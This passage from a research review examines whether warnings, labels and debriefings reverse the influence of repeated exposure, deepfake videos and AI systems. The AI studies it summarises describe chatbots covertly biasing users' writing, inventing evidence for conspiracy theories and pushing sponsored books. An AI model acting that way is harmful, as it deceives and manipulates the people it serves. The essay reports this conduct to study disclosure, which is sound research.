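In *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, Chow, Rhodes and colleagues found no mere-exposure effect in four experiments with faces, each with 92 to 96 people. In each experiment, the data favoured no effect over an effect by at least 16 to 1. Most participants noticed that the faces repeated, so discounting might explain the result, but so might many other things. The experiments were also too small to detect an increase as slight as the one Van Dessel and colleagues found.

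In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) still find that repeated exposure increases liking. People preferred items shown nine times to items shown less often. Mrkva and Van Boven attribute this mainly to salience, meaning that frequent items stand out from the others. In one experiment, showing an item nine times increased liking more when the other items appeared fewer than nine times than when they appeared more than nine times. If this explanation is right, telling people that their liking comes from ease of processing would point them to the wrong cause.

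The effect therefore seems to be real for some materials, such as logos on lecture slides, but small or absent for others.

### Knowing about the exposure and knowing what it did

When Anna recognises a logo, she knows she has seen it before, but she may not suspect that seeing it made her like it. To discount the effect, she needs to know both things and judge how much liking to take away. The students who recognised logos on their lecture slides knew only that they had seen them before. The participants in 1994 also believed only that they had seen the items before, and for the new items this was false. Neither experiment shows what happens when people learn the cause of their liking.

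Fang and colleagues came closest in their second study, with 304 students. The students saw the banner ads as before, but with soft music playing through headphones. Before rating the ad, some read that the music might affect their judgement and that they should ignore its influence. Others read that the music might make things easier to process, or that it might stir up feelings, and that they should ignore the ease or the feelings. The table gives average ratings of the ad on a nine-point scale.

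| What students read about the music | Never saw the ad | Saw the ad five times | Difference | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75 | 5.92 | 1.17 | |
| It may affect your judgement | 4.76 | 5.77 | 1.01 | 86% |
| It may make things easier to process | 4.81 | 4.72 | −0.09 | −8% |
| It may stir up feelings | 4.83 | 4.74 | −0.09 | −8% |

The vague caution left most of the effect in place, while both specific explanations removed it. Students who had never seen the ad gave about the same rating whichever instructions they read, so the instructions didn't just make everyone harsher. Students also couldn't easily have given the answer the experimenters wanted, because they didn't recognise the ad and so couldn't tell whether they had any added liking to remove. But each group had only 36 to 40 students, and about half of the effect could have survived the specific explanations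 without the study detecting it.

The explanation was also false, because the ease came from repetition, not the music. Naming the true cause might work just as well, or it might work less well. Music is plainly no reason to like a camera, but people may think that a brand they keep seeing is probably established and safe. In an earlier study that Van Dessel and colleagues cite, telling people how often items would appear changed their reactions to those items on indirect measures before any had appeared. Telling Anna that she has seen a logo twenty times might therefore give her another reason to like it. The students with the music were also told to ignore their ease or feelings, an instruction that a disclosure need not include.

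Some evidence suggests that people don't correct their likings for familiarity unprompted. In *The Mere Exposure Effect*, a later paper with the same main title, Lee (2001) had participants count the triangles in abstract patterns that appeared up to six times. They later chose either the pattern they liked more or the one with more triangles. For patterns shown six times, people seemed to correct for repetition when judging triangles but not when judging what they liked. Fang and colleagues object that the question about triangles would have reminded people of the counting task, while the question about liking would not. The people choosing what they liked may not have recognised the patterns.

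None of these experiments measured how much of people's liking remained after they were told that repetition had caused it, and there may be no published study that did. Such a study would be easy to design, but if the effect were as small as the one Van Dessel and colleagues found on liking ratings (about 0.07 standard deviations), it would need roughly 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even the effect's complete removal. A study using banner ads would be more practical, provided that the much larger effect Fang and colleagues found can be replicated.

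## Does a warning that a video is fake stop it from shaping judgement?

Unlike a repeated logo, a deepfake video can convey a specific claim, such as that someone confessed to a crime. A viewer who knows the confession is fake has an obvious reason to ignore it. Most experiments on this question warn viewers before the video, so they test whether a warning prevents it from influencing judgement, not whether disclosure afterwards undoes that influence.

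### A confession in a bar

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants read a brief introduction to John Carter, an invented local government official, and watched a one-minute video of him in a bar, apparently filmed in secret. In the script, which appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Seeing is Believing*, Carter says he took a cash bribe and hid it in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

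The video had three versions. In the real one, an actor played Carter. In the deepfake, software replaced the actor's face with another man's. The control version was the real video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words, so the control group saw a man talking in a bar but never heard him confess.

Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read only a general warning to be aware that deepfakes exist. Both warnings came with a short explanation of what a deepfake is. Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") through 0 ("impossible to say") to 3 ("definitely yes").

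In the first experiment, guilt ratings averaged −0.40 in the control group and 0.87 among people who saw the fake after a specific warning. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office, so the warning didn't stop the video from influencing their judgement. The second experiment added an unwarned group, which shows how much the warning helped.

| Video and warning | Carter is guilty | Share of the video's effect on guilt that remained | The video is a deepfake |
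|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out (control) | −0.29 | | 0.00 |
| Fake, no warning | 2.14 | | 0.27 |
| Fake, general warning | 0.73 | 42% | 0.18 |
| Fake, specific warning | 0.62 | 37% | 1.88 |
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | | 0.33 |
| Real, general warning | 1.49 | 72% | −0.18 |
| Real, specific (and false) warning | 1.29 | 64% | 0.97 |

The persistence share for the specific warning is (0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29), or about 37%. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the rough 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 65%. Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Among people who saw the fake, 86.5% of the unwarned and 47.1% of the specifically warned judged Carter guilty because of what the video showed, compared with 10.4% of the control group. The persistence share on this measure is 48%.

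The attention check may have made both shares too high. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded anyone who had heard the confession but could not correctly say where Carter had hidden the money. Someone who took the warning as a reason not to listen would probably have failed this check, even though ignoring a fake confession is sensible.

The third experiment used a different kind of story and a video that AI generated from scratch. It featured Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer.

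In the video, she apologises to her followers because someone saw her eating a burger in a restaurant. Among people who saw the fake, 87.5% of those given no warning and 56% of those given a specific warning believed the story because of the video. The warning again helped only partly. This experiment had no control group, so it can't provide a persistence share.

### Accepting the warning and using the video anyway

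Many participants relied on the fake video even though they believed the warning, so disbelief alone does not explain the video's effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the fake said that it was a deepfake. 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty and gave the video's content as a reason, compared with 12 of the 100 people in the control group. The 52 gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as for all 75, so people who accepted the warning thought Carter just as guilty as people who did not. The other two experiments had similar results; in the third, 15 of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on the video.

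Clark and Lewandowsky describe these people as knowing that the video was fake, which may be too strong because they grouped "maybe yes" answers with "probably yes" and "definitely yes". Someone who thinks a video might be fake can reasonably think that the man in it might be guilty. The results would be more troubling if people who were certain that the video was fake had relied on it just as often.

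Many participants also seem to have wanted to check the video for themselves. Of the 52 who thought it was fake, 22 mentioned the warning as a reason, while 32 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect. In the third experiment, 6 of 30 mentioned the warning and 24 the video. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people didn't trust the warning. The warning may also have prompted people to look for defects, which they then reported. These fakes dated from 2022 to 2024 and had defects to find, but viewers of a flawless fake would have only the warning to rely on.

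### How a general warning can work without convincing anyone

The general warning lowered guilt ratings from 2.14 to 0.73, about as much as the specific warning did. But people who read the general warning were no more likely to think the video was a deepfake than people who read no warning.

Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that the general warning made people less sure of video evidence as a whole. They take this idea from Vaccari and Chadwick's *Deepfakes and disinformation* (2020), which found in an experiment that British viewers of deepfakes were more likely to feel uncertain than to be misled, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. On this account, the warning can work without convincing viewers that Carter's confession is fake, as long as they stop treating a video as proof.

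But the unwarned viewers were also unsure whether the video was fake, averaging 0.27, and they still judged Carter guilty. The order of the questions might explain why. If people rated Carter's guilt first, the unwarned may not have considered deepfakes until the next question mentioned them. The general warning would then have raised the same doubt a few minutes earlier, in time to affect the judgement of guilt. Asking the questions in the opposite order would test this.

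The two warnings may also differ more than the average ratings suggest. After the general warning, 62.5% of people who saw the fake still judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% after the specific one. With 40 and 34 people in these groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A witness who never spoke

Larger experiments suggest that more than 37% of a deepfake's effect survives a specific warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Clark and Lewandowsky were among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast claimed to have recognised the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. A control group saw no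 video.

The warning was stronger than the one about Carter because it added that the content was "likely to be false". It made people less inclined to think Whittaker guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than the control group did. In the first experiment, roughly 60% of the video's effect remained despite the warning, an estimate calculated from the published test statistics assuming groups of equal size.

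In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning lowered guilt ratings more when she was introduced as a doctor, although Spearing and colleagues had expected it to work better when people already had a reason to distrust her. By the same rough calculation, the video kept about two thirds of its effect after the warning for the doctor and four fifths for the socialite. The socialite video with a warning still had about half the effect of the doctor video without one.

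By the same calculation, people who had read the warning still thought Whittaker guiltier when the supposed witness was a doctor. The woman's honesty should make no difference if the video is fake, because she never accused anyone, so they seem to have still treated her words as testimony. But the warning said only that the content was likely false, so someone who gave the video a small chance of being real would have had some reason to care who she was.

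Spearing and colleagues also gave the woman an Indian accent, expecting British participants to find her less credible. Participants instead found her more credible and were less likely to think the video was fake. This may be because people notice unnatural speech more easily in a familiar accent, which again suggests that viewers rely on defects they can detect themselves.

Spearing and colleagues use the mental-model account of the continued-influence effect to explain why the warning did not fully work. Somebody drove the car, and the story names no other suspect, so ignoring the accusation leaves a gap in the account of what happened. This may explain why the accusation against Whittaker persisted more than the retracted accusations that John had an affair or kicked his dog. It explains the results for Carter less well, because nothing in the story needed a bribe to explain it.

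The medium may not matter much. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that deepfakes were about as believable as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found no conclusive evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive, partly because many of the studies didn't compare them with other kinds of misinformation.

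### Real politicians

Nobody had an opinion of Carter or Whittaker before the experiments. By contrast, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of more than 3,000 adults in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues used deepfakes of two real politicians. American participants saw either a genuine political speech or a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. In the Netherlands, the deepfake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

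Participants found both deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching the deepfakes. Opinions fell most among people who had previously supported the politician. Opponents' opinions were already so low that they had little room to fall further.

Some participants watched the video and then immediately read a fact-check that refuted its claims point by point, which is closer to a debriefing than to a warning. According to Petrova, the fact-check made people believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. Sherman and Kim found a similar split between belief and liking. Other participants read general advice on spotting false news before the video, and it had almost no effect.

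The fact-check may have failed because most viewers already doubted the videos. Whatever lowered their opinion of Pelosi or Buma probably didn't depend on believing that the speech was real. In another experiment, though, a fact-check greatly reduced the damage that fake scandal videos did to an innocent politician, and in some cases removed it.

The damage to Pelosi and Buma had also largely faded by the end of the week. A correction's apparent failure ten minutes after a video may therefore matter less than you might expect, at least when people see the fake only once or twice rather than many times, as they might during an election campaign.

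### Is the fake part of the story?

The most serious objection to the experiments with Carter and Whittaker is that the situation was invented. An experimenter introduces a fictional man, shows a video of him confessing and asks whether he is guilty. Participants have almost nothing else to go on and may assume that the experimenter showed them the video for a reason. They might then treat the confession as a clue to what happened in the story, even if they are told that the video is fake.

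Clark and Lewandowsky reply that people readily judge fictional characters, and that few viewers of a film would call a murderer innocent because the film is fiction. This partly supports the objection, because viewers accept the murder because the film shows it, and some participants may have accepted Carter's bribe for the same reason. Clark and Lewandowsky also reply, more convincingly, that participants discussed the evidence and its credibility in their written explanations, and that none seemed confused about the layers of fiction. But people who had assumed, without saying so, that the video was part of the plot might also have written "he admitted that he took the money". Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

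Studies with real people are less open to the objection. Scherer's *Lessons learned* describes an experiment in which 1,346 people saw either one of three deepfakes of Donald Trump withdrawing his false claims about wind energy or a real video of him on another subject. All three deepfakes reduced belief in the claims, although nearly 80% of participants recognised that the videos were fake. Some of this effect may have come from the participants who were fooled. A deepfake of Trump can also present a good argument about wind energy even if viewers know it is fake, whereas Carter's confession contains no argument that would hold if he hadn't made it.

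Participants may also have suspected a trick, since psychologists often deceive people. In one group they would have been right, because the specific warning was attached to a real video. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of such suspicion in the written answers, and point out that even people who believed the warning relied on the video. That is a fair reply, though there is still doubt about how firmly those people believed the warning.

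Another objection is that Carter might have taken a bribe even though the confession was fake, so warned viewers were right to leave the possibility open. But they leaned towards guilt, while the control group's average answer was close to "impossible to say", and they had no better evidence of a bribe than the control group did. They could have reasoned that nobody would frame a man without some grounds for suspicion, but a forger might equally choose an honest target.

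Participants were warned before they saw the video, so these results are limited evidence about people who learn the truth later. Clark and Lewandowsky debriefed everyone at the end but did not ask about Carter's guilt again. Warnings often work better than later corrections, so a debriefing might leave more than 37% of the effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found that a general caution about AI errors did not by itself reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together removed the article's influence.

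### Doubting real videos

A warning can also weaken evidence that people ought to believe. The general warning lowered guilt ratings for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, a drop equal to 28% of that video's effect. It removed 58% of the fake's effect. This difference may be due to chance, because the experiment found no reliable sign that warnings affected the two videos differently.

Whether such a warning does more good than harm depends on how common fakes are. If one video in a hundred were a deepfake, and the general warning always had the effects it had here, it would lower suspicion by 1.41 points for the one fake and by 0.69 points for each of the 99 real videos. That is a poor trade, even though some extra caution about video is reasonable now that anyone can fake it. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether. They cite *The Negative Consequences of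 Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022), which found that such warnings made people distrust real videos without helping them to recognise fake ones.

An accurate, specific warning should do less of this damage, although it can still spread some doubt. Spearing and colleagues found that people who had read their warning also rated the voiceover about the witness as less reliable, but the study did not test whether the doubt extended to later videos. A false warning does more direct damage. People who read that Carter's real confession was a deepfake tended to believe the warning, and their guilt ratings fell to 1.29. The same false warning had no reliable effect on how people judged the real video of Amelia Palmer, and 79% still believed the story because of what they saw.

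Someone caught on camera can gain by calling the video fake, which is known as the liar's dividend. Marquart reports an experiment in which accusations that an authentic video was misinformation or disinformation made it less credible for at least three days, but did not change people's views on the policy it discussed. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) also found that false claims of fakery can discredit genuine recordings. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that politicians can win back support by denying real scandals, though such denials were less believable against a video than against a written report. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that even without a denial, people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading politician from their own party in a scandal.

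## Does telling people about an AI's bias or authorship reverse its effect on their views?

Viewers warned that a video is fake know which evidence to ignore. But an AI system can also change people's minds by offering only the true points that favour one side. Someone who learns of this afterwards has to work out what they would think if they had heard both sides, because there is no false claim to discard.

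### Writing with a biased assistant

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on autocomplete, the feature that suggests the next words as a person types. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports the experiments, and Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

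In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could add to their essay with the tab key. The researchers had set up the model to favour standardised tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then rated their opinion of standardised testing on a five-point scale, among unrelated questions that disguised the study's purpose.

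People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, this comparison is less reliable than a randomized one. However, they were probably the people who disagreed with the assistant most, which would tend to hide a shift towards its position.

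The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

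Some participants read a warning about the assistant's bias before they started. Others read a debriefing straight after the essay, presumably before they gave their final opinion. Neither reduced the shift in their views, although the researchers had expected the warning to help because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither disclosure "made any dent", but also that disclosure "didn't reliably reduce" the influence. A rough calculation favors the second, more cautious statement. Suppose the 1,097 participants were divided equally among four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, assistant with warning, assistant with debriefing), and individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about one point. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be about ±0.17 points. If the assistant again shifted opinions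 by nearly half a point, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a debriefing that removed the whole shift, but could easily have missed one that removed a third of it.

The content of the disclosures matters too. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, says participants heard "before, and after" that the AI was biased. Science News compares the message to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but a warning about mistakes, unlike one about bias, doesn't suggest that the tool pushes people in a particular direction. Neither description mentions telling participants which side the suggestions favoured or that the researchers had arranged the bias. If the disclosures left this out, participants had little idea what to correct for, and a fuller explanation might have worked better.

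### Knowing about the tool and knowing about oneself

Most participants didn't notice the bias by themselves. About three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. Some who called the suggestions balanced may already have agreed with them. But if not knowing about the bias had been the main problem, the disclosures should have helped more than they did.

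A person can accept that the assistant was biased and still think it had no effect on them. They remember rejecting some suggestions and keeping those that seemed right, so they see nothing to correct.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant set up to take one side. Each person then watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused, typically for two seconds, and often before people had finished thinking of their own points. Writers began to spend their time judging suggestions instead of coming up with ideas. When they agreed with a suggestion, they developed it in their own words. They felt in full control throughout because they could always edit the text.

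Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. They also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions and found that seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted whether it appeared in the final essay, even after controlling for text writers had accepted directly. This would explain how the assistant could influence people who never pressed the tab key. However, the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so a writer about to discuss loneliness would probably have seen more suggestions about loneliness anyway. The analysis may therefore overestimate how many ideas came from the assistant. Bhat, Jakesch and Naaman also worked on the autocomplete experiments, so the two studies are not independent.

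If this account is right, writers can't easily use a debriefing that comes after they have written the essay. The essay already contains their own examples and reasons, and nothing shows which of these they would have thought of without help. The students who wrote explanations in the firefighter experiments were in a similar position, and they also kept much of their belief after the debriefing.

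Williams-Ceci suggests three ways writing could change an attitude. People may change their opinion to match what they have written because a mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may treat the essay as evidence of what they think. Or writing may leave one side's arguments fresher in their minds than the other's.

The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations, but the explanations suggest different results for the debriefing. Learning that a biased tool had helped with the essay should relieve the discomfort, since the writer can blame the tool for the mismatch. It should also make the essay weaker evidence of the writer's own opinion. But it would not make the arguments less fresh in the writer's mind. The debriefing's failure therefore fits the last explanation best, unless people still regarded the essay as entirely their own work, as most seem to have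 done.

Reading the fixed list of arguments should also have made one side's arguments fresh, but it had less effect than the assistant, which is evidence against freshness as the explanation. The preprint concluded that the assistant worked partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, reprinted by beSpacific, says only that easier access to the arguments does not fully explain the effect. The abstract's narrower claim is better supported, because writing with an assistant differs from reading a list in several ways. For example, the suggestions arrive one at a time, when the writer is looking for something to say.

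### Two warnings that helped

Warnings about AI have worked in other experiments. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a notice halved a chatbot's influence. The notice began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and stated the position the chatbot would defend. Participants who saw it had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. They later reported arguing against the chatbot in their heads more than other participants did, and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not end the conversation early, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

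People can argue more easily against a chatbot that openly defends a position than against an autocomplete suggestion for their own sentence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings about autocomplete would need to appear beside the suggestions as people write. That placement might help, but the "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues kept on screen had no reliable effect.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also found a benefit. In the first of three experiments set in a medical context, participants read about an AI's reliability, described either as its rate of accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations and to pick up the AI's biases. Such a warning may be easier to use in medicine, where participants can look for signs that a recommendation is plainly wrong, than with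 opinions about the death penalty, which can't be checked in that way.

### A chatbot that lied, and a second one that said so

Disclosure after the fact worked strikingly well in one set of AI studies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans in four studies to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against that theory, and in most of the studies it was allowed to invent evidence.

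The people who had heard the case for the theory then read that the AI might have used false information, and had to confirm that they understood this. Next they talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Participants rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the first conversation, and again after the correction. The table shows changes from the first rating.

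| | After an AI argued for the theory | Same people after the disclosure and correction | After an AI argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (safeguards removed from the AI) | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Second study (standard AI) | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

If the first rating stands in for a control group, the persistence share is about −43% in the first study and −27% in the second. Costello and colleagues write that the correction "more than undid" the effect. In their fourth study, three newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and the correction reversed those increases too.

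People had good reason to end up believing the theories less than they did at the start, so the negative share doesn't necessarily show overcorrection. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, and the second AI gave participants reasons for doubt that they might never have heard. A better comparison would be with people who received the correction without having been misled first. The closest available group heard only the case against the theory and finished six to ten points lower than those who had first heard the case for it. Some of the original influence may therefore have survived, or the second AI may have been less persuasive because its job was to rebut particular claims rather than make the strongest case against the theory.

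Participants may also have lowered their ratings to please the researchers, especially after confirming that they had probably been exposed to false claims. The fourth study provides some evidence against this. In that study, people whose first AI had argued against a theory also had a corrective conversation afterwards, and their lowered belief persisted. If people were taking back whatever the first AI had led them to say, belief should have risen again in this group. But the AI that argued against the theory had usually made fewer false claims, so there was less to correct.

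The disclosure and the rebuttal always came together, so the studies don't show what disclosure alone would have done. The autocomplete experiment tested something closer to that, and found no benefit. Costello and colleagues also measured belief immediately after the correction, when the rebuttals were fresh. Earlier experiments that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found that a chatbot's influence can last for weeks, so a correction would have to last as long to be of much use.

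A rebuttal also needs false claims to correct. In the third study, the instructions required the AI to use only accurate arguments. It refused to argue for some theories and was much less persuasive overall, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. It could do this by stressing suspicious facts and omitting the context that made them harmless. A second AI that corrected only false statements would have little to correct in such a conversation, or in the output of an autocomplete tool that cited the Eighth Amendment.

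When Salvi and colleagues debriefed their readers, they named the promoted books but did not rebut anything the chatbot had said. Before the debriefing, 30% to 39% of participants in each group wanted to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. The fall of about five percentage points in the persuaded groups amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had wanted their book.

Even that fall may not reflect a loss of the chatbot's influence. In another group, the chatbot listed the promoted books first but described every book neutrally. Only 27% of that group chose a promoted book, compared with the 20% expected by chance, yet the proportion keeping their book fell by 3.2 percentage points after the debriefing. Most of those who gave up their book had not chosen a promoted one. They seem more likely to have been annoyed at the deception than to have changed their minds about the book,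 and annoyance may explain much of the fall in the other groups too.

The chatbots' tactics suggest why naming the sponsored books might not be enough. The chatbots praised those books but also raised doubts about the others, and customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had raised such doubts. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. A customer who learns which books were sponsored may discount the praise for them and still feel that the alternatives sounded dull.

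### Does it matter who wrote an argument?

An AI label reveals less than any of these disclosures, because it only identifies the author. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about the author.

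The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label plausibly removed at most about 18% of the effect. This null result is much more precise than the one for autocomplete. People who saw the human label moved about one point more than those who saw the AI label, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The labels also didn't reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

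Disbelief in the label can't explain this result, because 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Nor did they all already know that AI had written the message. Among people who saw no label, only 31% thought it had, while 39% thought a human had. In this respect the study improves on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

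Unlike the autocomplete results, these results do not show that disclosure failed. Suppose a message argues that colleges should pay athletes because their games earn the colleges a great deal of money. If the games do earn that much, and if people who earn money for an institution deserve a share, the argument is just as good when a machine writes it. A reader who finds it convincing and then learns who wrote it has no reason to change their mind, so the correct persistence share for that reader is 100%.

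Authorship matters when readers have to take a claim on trust. Few people would check how much college sport earns, and someone who thinks AI often invents figures should believe the message less after seeing the label. But Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors by hand, so readers who trusted the messages were not misled. The word "expert" on the label also gave readers a reason to trust them. It would be a fairer test of whether people discount a source when they should to give them a message full of invented statistics, labelled only "AI-generated". According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), the participants took part in July 2024 and GPT-4o wrote the messages, so opinions of AI may have changed since.

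Learning that an assistant was biased gives people a better reason to reconsider. The bias does not make the argument about the Eighth Amendment any worse, but the tool left out arguments on the other side, and an assistant with the opposite bias would presumably have pushed the writer the other way. The sensible response is to look for the missing arguments, or at least to hold the new opinion less firmly. People need not return to their old opinions, which may have been poorly informed, so some of the shift that survived the debriefing may have been reasonable. People who knew of the bias shifted about as much as people who did not, which is harder to justify.

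### When the label removes the evidence

AI labels have more effect on pictures. A photograph of a politician in handcuffs supports the claim that police arrested him, because somebody had to be there to take it. If AI made the picture, that support disappears. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images in two experiments. On average, labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

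The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment, labelling an image as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while labelling it as altered, manipulated or fabricated lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and said the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. People may have read the bare AI label literally, as a description of how the image was made and not as a judgement on the claim.

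These reductions are fairly small, but we can't tell what fraction of the images' influence they represent, because everyone saw a post, with or without a label, and there was no unexposed group for comparison. The labels appeared with the posts, so these experiments, like most of those on deepfakes, tested prevention. Because every image was misleading, the experiments also could not show whether the same labels would make people doubt true claims.

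In both experiments, the plain AI label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. People who recognise a picture as artificial may still find it funny or striking enough to share, and the people they send it to may see it without the label.

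## What kind of disclosure works best, and does its effect last?

Telling people that a writing assistant was biased had no detectable effect on their opinions, but telling people that a chatbot had lied, and rebutting its lies, eliminated the chatbot's influence. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke offered a way to think about such differences. They called an unwanted influence on a judgement "mental contamination" and argued that to correct it, people must know about it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgement by that amount.

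*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) gives a similar list, and one of its experiments incidentally showed why wanting to correct matters. Students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of an exam that students would have to pass to graduate. The speaker had worked at the rival University of Michigan, and in an interview he had either praised or insulted Ohio State's students. Some students then read an instruction not to let their feelings about him affect their view of the exam.

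Midway through the study, Michigan beat Ohio State's undefeated football team. Before the game, students who got the instruction reported trying harder to ignore their feelings than the other students did (8.2 versus 6.9 on an 11-point scale). After the game, the two groups' ratings were 5.1 and 4.8, and the instruction no longer affected opinions of the exam. The students knew as much about the possible bias as before, but they no longer seemed to mind being biased against a man from Michigan.

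Disclosure can inform people of an influence, but it can't make them want to correct for it. The table shows what people learn from different kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | That something may have influenced them | Which way it pushed | How far it pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | No | No | No |
| Notice that an AI can make mistakes | Only that errors are possible | No | No |
| Notice that a chatbot is biased, without naming the side | Yes | No | No |
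| Notice naming the position a chatbot will defend | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraction or outcome debriefing | Yes | Yes | Only if the belief rested entirely on the false claim |
| Process debriefing | Yes | Yes | Roughly: further than people tend to think |

The results for AI fit this table fairly well. Labeling a persuasive message as AI-written left its effect almost unchanged, while a notice stating the chatbot's position halved the chatbot's influence. The warehouse fire results fit less well. Most readers could repeat the correction when asked, yet they still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, perhaps because the correction didn't come to mind. Wilson and Brekke's conditions are therefore probably necessary, but a person who meets them must also remember the disclosure later.

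### Correcting too far

Suppose Anna wants to remove the effect of the puppy photographs from her rating of the tea. She knows that they raised the rating, but not by how much, so she may subtract too little or too much.

Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, distinguish two ways of correcting a judgement. One is to recompute it without the tainted information. A voter who learns that a bribery report was false, for example, can go back to the candidate's record. The other is to adjust the answer, moving it away from the suspected influence by a guessed amount. People have to do this when they have no untainted information to go back to, as with Anna, who has never tasted the tea.

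In their experiment, 83 students listened to ten tones, each preceded by a word that they had to write down. Some students heard four words that meant "friendly" or "helpful", and others heard four that meant "dishonourable". After a task with numbers, everyone heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gives a struggling friend the questions for an exam. This is both helpful and dishonest, so the earlier words could sway the students' judgement of him either way. Just before the story, half of the students answered questions that reminded them of the first task, such as how many of the words had been adjectives.

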